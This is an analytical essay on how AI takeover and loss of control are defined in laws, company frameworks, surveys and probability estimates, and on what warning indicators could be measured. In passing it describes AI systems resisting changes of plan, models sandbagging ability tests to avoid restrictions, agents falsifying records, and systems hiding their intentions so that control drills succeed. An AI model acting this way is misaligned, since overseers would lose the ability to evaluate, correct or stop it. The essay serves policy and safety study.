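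*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a narrower claim about aligned AI. It argues that because humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, it could be a grave mistake not to let a better decision-maker take over, and that doing so might even increase people's effective control. That is easy to accept if the AI still carries out what people want, as a good pilot takes passengers where they want to go. But if people and the AI still disagree after both have thought carefully, letting the AI decide no longer means carrying out what people want.

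### Growiec and Prettner's model

Growiec and Prettner's model separates takeover from disaster with two further probabilities. Let *m* be the chance that an AI which has taken over is misaligned from the start, and *n* the chance that an initially aligned AI is not corrigible. They treat both as routes to "doom", meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

P(doom | takeover) = m + (1 − m)n.

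If both chances are 50 per cent, doom follows three-quarters of takeovers. If both are 10 per cent, it follows 19 per cent. These numbers are meant only as illustrations. Even an AI that begins with excellent goals adds to the risk, because its actions might have side effects that nobody recognises until later. For example, rapid growth might severely change the climate, and the AI might resist a change of plan.

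In the remaining cases, the AI is aligned and stays that way. People can no longer interfere, but the AI keeps updating its understanding of what is good for them, and they enjoy enormous wealth. Growiec and Prettner call this cornucopia. It seems to be disenfranchisement by Bales's definition. Growiec and Prettner also expect takeover to be irreversible, so it is odd that they use "permanent disempowerment" only in their definition of doom. They must mean something narrower by the phrase, closer to being stuck in a drastically worse life.

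The oddity comes partly from how they measure welfare. Their benevolent planner adds up the utility that people get from consumption over time, allowing for the chance of extinction. The formula doesn't include having a say in decisions, so a world where people decided everything would score the same as one where they decided nothing, if consumption and extinction risk were equal. They mention that a lack of meaningful agency might eventually harm people's psychology, but they model this as a hidden danger, not as a loss in itself. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would therefore rate cornucopia lower than they do.

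### The case against accepting AI successors

Growiec and Prettner also give reasons to doubt that a worthy successor would arise by luck. Humanity can't state exactly what it values, so developers must aim at substitutes such as income or reported satisfaction, and a substitute tends to stop tracking the real goal when a powerful system optimises for it. They write that there is only one way to specify the right goals and many ways to get them wrong. This is a version of the claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth because its rulers left out one important thing, such as whether anyone was conscious to enjoy it.

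Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* presents a conversation in which Hanson asks for an example of a worrying change in values. The other speaker suggests AIs that just want to make profit, and Hanson answers that people already want profit. But people also want friends, holidays and a decent reputation, and they usually spend their profits on other things. An agent that wanted only profit would share one human value and could still create a world containing nothing that people cared about.

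The best answer to the fragility argument is that real AIs may not have random goals. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people picture an unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, and that this stereotype is probably much of the reason they think a future shaped by one would have little value. The evidence for the stereotype's influence is weak, since it comes from a Twitter poll, but the point about goals doesn't depend on it. An AI that had absorbed human culture could be misaligned with its developer and still care about knowledge or happiness. It is unknown how much of that would survive later rounds of self-improvement.

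There are two further objections to rule by a successor that seems to have good values. First, if it takes power without asking, people haven't agreed to it, even if the result is good. Second, if people are wrong about its values, they can't correct the mistake. Growiec and Prettner say that alignment has to work on the first critical attempt, because an AI that has taken control won't allow anyone to switch it off or reprogram it. This is a reason to wait. People could probably still choose a worthy successor after another 50 years of study, but if they chose the wrong one, they couldn't try again. However, waiting could also prolong diseases that a capable AI might have cured.

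Bales points out that rule by an AI majority might be just if such AIs already existed, without that being a reason to create them. This has practical consequences for Barnett's scenario. Suppose 8 billion humans share a democracy with 80 billion AIs. With equal votes, humans would have about 9 per cent of the total. Carlsmith allows that sufficiently sophisticated systems could have just claims to political rights, so denying the AIs a vote might be a serious injustice. People who don't want to live under an AI majority would therefore do much better to object before anyone creates the AIs than to deny them the vote afterwards.

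### Would human rulers be better?

An AI takeover might not be worse than the human rule it replaced. Bales notes in a footnote that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from a loss of democratic control. Similarly, a person who used obedient AI to seize power, in what is called an AI-enabled coup, wouldn't necessarily treat people better than an AI that took over.

There are reasons to fear a human who seizes the world more than an AI that does. Such a person is unlikely to be typical, and may be unusually ruthless or vengeful. Rulers have enemies they want to punish, whereas an AI that cared only about its own projects would gain nothing from humiliating anyone. An AI might also have kept some of the honesty and restraint its developers tried to give it. But an AI that seized the world would be atypical too, because the seizure would be evidence that its training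 had failed badly. Its developers' good intentions would therefore offer limited reassurance.

There are also reasons to fear an AI more than a human dictator. Even a selfish dictator enjoys some of the same things as other people, and would probably leave a world that contained some of them. Given centuries and vast wealth, he might reflect and become more generous. An AI that was indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of worker programs that could feel pain, if pain made them work better. On the other hand, AIs might be conscious too, perhaps more intensely than humans, and few humans try to make the universe as happy as possible even when they have the means.

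These arguments don't settle how rule by a person compares with rule by an AI, because so much depends on which person and which AI. It is also hard to guard against both. Obedient AI makes it easier for a person to stage a coup, but an AI that refuses to help its owner stage one must sometimes act against the wishes of the person in charge of it. If its judgement turned out to be bad, that independence would make it harder to control.

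## How the definition changes laws, surveys and probability estimates

Legislators need a definition that a company's lawyers can apply, and survey researchers need one that fits into a single question, so both usually replace "takeover" with something narrower or easier to check. These replacements differ so much that the same event could fall under one official text but not another, and one person can honestly give several very different probabilities of disaster, depending on the question.

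### What the official texts cover

Officials mostly write about "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written for governments by a large group of experts, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems are "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. In the previous year's edition, the second condition was "with no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). If people could stop a system only by switching off the internet for a month, the 2026 definition would apply because the cost would be extreme, but the 2025 definition would not because they would have a clear path.

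Neither version requires the systems to control anything. A program that copied itself faster than anyone could delete it would be outside everyone's control even if it did nothing else. Like the four-part definition of takeover, the word "anyone's" also excludes AI that faithfully serves a coup leader. The experts concentrate on what they call active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, rather than passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Most versions of gradual disempowerment therefore fall outside their main discussion.

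*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 wording to limit the term to catastrophic and existential cases, which need a different emergency response from lesser ones. But the wording doesn't mention harm, so it sets this limit only if every case in which nobody can recapture a system is also catastrophic. The self-copying program shows that this needs a separate argument.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a set of commitments that companies can sign to show that they meet their duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) under the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to assess four specified risks, including loss of control, which the code defines as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This describes losing control of a single model, not a change in who decides civilisation's future. The definition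 could also cover openly released models. If a company publishes a model's weights and a million people download them, each person can shut down their own copy, but nobody can shut down all of them. The wording doesn't settle whether humans have then lost the ability to shut down "a model".

California and New York define the danger by measurable harm. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

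- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced this with California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. An incident that killed 60 people and did little damage would count under the amended law but not under the original one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act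 for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The "single incident" requirement limits which takeovers meet the threshold. An AI that injured ten people in each of a hundred separate incidents would not meet it, even if the incidents formed a clear pattern, and neither would a gradual transfer of wealth to AI systems. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also specifies that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, even if an AI caused the fall and it ruined every investor in the company.

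Both states separately require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury, even to one person. Neither statute defines loss of control, so a company would have to decide whether, for example, a warehouse robot that ignored one command and broke a worker's arm was out of control or just faulty.

Four invented cases show how far these texts differ from one another and from the four-part definition.

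| Case | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | EU Code | California and New York, catastrophic risk | Four-part definition of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program copies itself across the internet, and nobody can remove it, but it does no harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and causes $2 billion of damage before engineers stop it an hour later | No | Yes, for an hour | Yes | No |
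| A model secretly loyal to one engineer kills 1,000 people on her orders | No, she controls it | Unclear | Probably, since it evades its developer's control | No |
| AI systems peacefully gain permanent power over a prosperous world and pursue their own goals | Yes, though it may be a passive case | Yes, if nobody can redirect them | No | Yes |

Only the last case is a takeover, and it is the one that the state laws are least able to recognise.

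### Why regulators prefer what they can observe

A reporting deadline has to run from a date that a company can identify. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred, and California gives them 15 days from discovering one. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company would struggle to apply such deadlines to humanity's loss of influence over the future, because that loss would be much harder to date than an injury.

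The EU Code's reporting deadlines also depend on visible events. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day rule covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage, so it could apply even if nobody was hurt.

Definitions based on observable facts also avoid arguments about machine minds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and states that its definitions assume nothing about whether AI systems are conscious. An inspector can therefore classify a model as deceptive without deciding whether it meant to deceive anyone. California's legislature made a similar choice when it told a state agency to review each year the definitions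 that determine which models and companies the law covers. The agency must consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies without relying on the developer.

Harm thresholds also exclude trivial cases. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event, and quotes a policy practitioner who called the concept "poorly defined to date". If every such event were reported to a regulator, the serious ones would be hard to find.

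The disadvantage of a law based on deaths and damage is that it could miss a takeover that did no measurable harm until it was complete. In the invented history where AI systems secretly seized the power grids in 2034, nobody died, no property burned, and people noticed only in 2041. The law would not have been triggered during those seven years.

Only one provision in the state laws might have helped. It requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. In the invented history, researchers found evidence of concealment in 2031, which could have triggered a report three years before the seizure. But the scope of the exception for tests could be disputed. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents falsified records during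 a test that was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception.

A report also doesn't stop anything by itself. The governments in the invented history knew about the concealment and left the systems running.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither California's law nor the EU Code defines loss of control completely enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI used inside a company, it proposes asking whether people can still reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes to the company's code. This test is narrower than the official definitions, but an auditor could check it by choosing a recent change and asking the engineers to undo it.

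### How AI developers describe the danger

Companies that build advanced AI also have to describe the danger, and one of them, Anthropic, names takeover directly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Carlsmith is one of the two lead authors, and Karnofsky, who wrote about AI defeating all of humanity, is another contributor.

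Anthropic's constitution counts "any kind of global takeover" among the most catastrophic outcomes, whether power goes to AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's or to people who use AI to seize it "illegitimately and non-collaboratively". It explicitly includes Anthropic and its employees among the people who might do this.

Under the constitution's wording, AIs are judged by their goals, whether they gain power by force or by winning elections, while people are judged by their methods, even if they would govern well. A coup by AIs with admirable goals would therefore not clearly count as either kind of takeover, although other rules in the document would forbid Claude to take part. Carlsmith's own distinction between bad-future and uncooperative takeovers applies both tests to AIs.

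Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that one of these rules requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. Another is that Claude should be "broadly safe", which Anthropic explains as not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct its values and behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to put this kind of safety above its ethics for now, because a model might have flawed values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it.

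The second rule, about oversight, is probably more useful in practice. A model almost never gets a request to disempower humanity, and no test could show directly that it would refuse to help with a plot that took 20 years and looked harmless at each step. But a tester can tell a model that its developer is about to retrain it and see whether it interferes. The company can therefore measure behavior in a single model that bears on the outcome it wants to avoid.

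OpenAI relies more on measurable harm. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its three main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. It lists the abilities to replicate autonomously and to undermine safeguards only as subjects for further research. An incident that causes $5 billion in damage could therefore count as catastrophic under California's law but fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

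Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closer to describing a system that escapes human direction. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, it covers misaligned models that could undermine human control. The paper also describes three other companies' approaches. Meta's 2026 policy deals with failures in people's ability to understand and oversee AI, including abilities that could contribute, such as an AI recognising when it is being monitored and behaving differently. xAI measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. NAVER, a South Korean company, reviews its models whenever their performance improves greatly.

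These companies can't measure takeover, so they measure things that might lead to it. A company that tracked only damage would overlook a model that quietly avoided its monitors. If it tracked only deception, it would overlook an honest model that obeyed a would-be dictator.

### What the surveys ask

Survey researchers face a different constraint because they can't explain a definition at length or ask what each person had in mind. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers several times, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. More than 2,700 researchers took part, and the survey used three versions of the question with different groups.

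| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are inconsistent. An inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, since people might also use AI they fully controlled to build a weapon. The more specific event can't be more likely than the general one, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no researcher gave contradictory answers. Naming a cause most likely brought a particular story to mind and made the outcome seem more plausible, although the groups could also have differed by chance.

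The means are about two to three times the medians, because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the same survey as showing a 5 per cent or a 19 per cent risk.

None of the three questions is about takeover alone. "Extinction" includes deaths from an AI-designed virus that a terrorist released. "Disempowerment of the human species" might or might not include a dictator who used obedient AI to rule everyone else. Because of the word "similarly", respondents must also decide which kinds of disempowerment are as severe as extinction, and people disagree about this. Matthew Barnett, who expects humans to end up rich but with a tiny share of the world's income, might answer only 5 per cent because he doesn't consider that future severe. A researcher who thought self-government essential might expect the same future and answer 60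 per cent.

Another question in the survey left out disempowerment. Respondents considered machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 per cent among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example of the last. The median for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, the same as in the first question about extinction or disempowerment, but the mean was much lower, at 9 per cent. This question measures how good the future is, so a benign takeover could belong in the best category.

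The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, avoids most of these ambiguities by counting people. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10 per cent of all humans dying within five years. Experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and 12 per cent for catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave 0.38 and 2.1 per cent.

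These questions have clear answers, but they leave out disempowerment. If AI systems took over and everyone lived, both would resolve as "no". The catastrophe question would resolve as "yes" if AI systems took over and killed half of humanity within five years, but also if a human army used AI weapons to kill the same number. So the tournament's 12 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the experts' probability of takeover.

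In a later project, the institute brought together people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical, and widened the definition of existential catastrophe to include unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant that world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The definition is precise, but no forecaster will live long enough to confirm that a collapse lasted that long. The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, more than 160 times the sceptics' median of 0.12 per cent.

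The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, including a steep fall in human numbers or wellbeing. The two groups' median estimates for these were about 40 and 30 per cent. The groups disagreed mostly about how soon and how completely things would go wrong, so a survey that asked only one of the two questions would have misrepresented both groups' views.

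### One person, several probabilities

Wording affects individual estimates in the same way. In 2023 Paul Christiano published a list of probabilities because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome", and his answer depended on what they meant.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but more advanced AI that they build eventually does | 7% |
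| AI takeover of either kind | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. He divided the 20 per cent into 11 percentage points for deaths caused by an AI takeover and 9 for deaths from other causes. His probability of "AI doom" could therefore be correctly reported as 11, 15, 20, 22 or 46 per cent, depending on how "doom" is defined.

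If nearly all takeovers happen within ten years of powerful AI, as Christiano believed, about 24 of his 46 percentage points are for futures that go irreversibly wrong without a takeover. Treating the 46 per cent as a probability of takeover would more than double his takeover estimate, which was 22 per cent. He put the chance of a takeover in which most people die at 11 per cent, so he expected most people to die in about half of takeovers. That is close to Greenblatt's later estimate of deaths, although Greenblatt was estimating the expected share of people killed and Christiano the chance that more than half would be killed.

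Probability estimates depend as much on the conditions they assume as on the outcome they describe. In discussion with readers, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50 per cent if nobody tried to avoid it, and 15 per cent given realistic efforts. One reader put the chance of disaster without effective intervention above 95 per cent. Christiano agreed that they really disagreed, but he thought "no effort" was badly defined, because a company that fixes a faulty product to please its customers also reduces the risk.

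He warned readers that the numbers have "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33, 50 or 66 per cent to the same question on different days. The difference between 20 and 22 per cent is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 22 and 46 per cent is more informative because he gave both figures at the same time and the larger one covers outcomes that the smaller one excludes.

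Carlsmith's 2021 estimate shows how the probability depends on where one stops in a chain of premises. He asked whether six premises would all hold by 2070, and assigned each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the dangerous kind of system | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
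| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 per cent. With a definition based on damage, the calculation would stop at the fourth premise and give 14 per cent, almost three times as much. It would stop at the fifth premise for a definition based on takeover, and including the sixth makes almost no difference to his figure.

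In 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The estimate had at least doubled in about a year while the definition stayed the same, so wording doesn't explain every difference between published numbers.

Different time limits explain part of the fourfold gap between Carlsmith's 5.4 per cent and Christiano's 22 per cent. Carlsmith counted only takeovers by 2070 and allowed a 35 per cent chance that the technology would not be feasible by then, while Christiano set no date. If the technology does become feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's figure rises to 5.4 ÷ 0.65, or 8.3 per cent, and the gap shrinks to less than threefold. The rest could reflect real disagreement, or it could arise because Carlsmith counted only takeovers that came about through misaligned power-seeking and began with a trillion dollars of damage. Both estimates are several years old and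 are better evidence of how wording affects estimates than of what either man believes today.

### What people could measure before a takeover

Better definitions would help forecasters, but governments would also like warning of a loss of control. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. Proposals for warning signs so far mostly concern the behaviour of individual AI systems. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply the military practice of "indications and warning", in which analysts watch for signs that an attack is coming. They combine seven indicators with warning levels from 0 to 5. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists the indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation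 (learning the wrong goal from training) and drift in a model's behaviour.

Some indicators are easier to measure than others. An auditor can count the computers a system has rented without permission, but goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect because the wrong goal can produce the right behaviour for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Until then, nobody could have told from its behaviour that it had learned to go to a location instead of collecting coins.

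Models can also recognise a test. In some experiments the report describes, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. This makes a good result less reassuring. Suppose that 10 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of safe ones. A model that passes has only about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20 per cent of them, a model that passes still has nearly a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10 per cent chance before the test.

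The report adds that nobody has established how capable a model must be before the risk justifies mandatory precautions, and that several abilities might be more dangerous together than separately. An indicator based on a fixed list of missing abilities can also go out of date quickly. The report found in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause a loss of control, and five months later about 1,200 agents organised themselves during OpenAI's hacking test.

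Where people use a system matters as well as what it can do. The report identifies three features of its surroundings: how critical the work is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Officials could record all three without knowing anything about the system's goals. For example, they could keep a register of power stations where AI can override a human operator, and note how many still have trained staff who could run them by hand. If the register grew while fewer stations had such staff, people would be becoming more vulnerable, even if every AI was perfectly obedient.

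Across society, statisticians could track the human share of income, the share of government decisions that officials make without AI, and whether changes in public opinion still lead to changes in policy. These measures are closer to what the definition of takeover describes, but each could change for harmless reasons. The human share of income might fall because AI had made everyone richer, and governments might ignore public opinion for a few years because of a war.

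None of these indicators measures takeover itself, partly because whether people have lost control for good depends on what they will be able to do later. A measurement taken today can only support a forecast of that. The combined effect of many AI systems could also leave people with no say even if every model passed its own safety test, as in the stories where competition between faithful AI systems drives the outcome.

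The most direct approach would be to try to take control back. A government could order the AI systems off a regional grid for a day and see whether engineers could keep the power on. The drill would be useful for finding accidental dependence, such as lost skills or missing manuals. Its success would be much weaker evidence that people could remove systems that were hiding their intentions, because systems able to block a real removal would have good reason to let the drill succeed.
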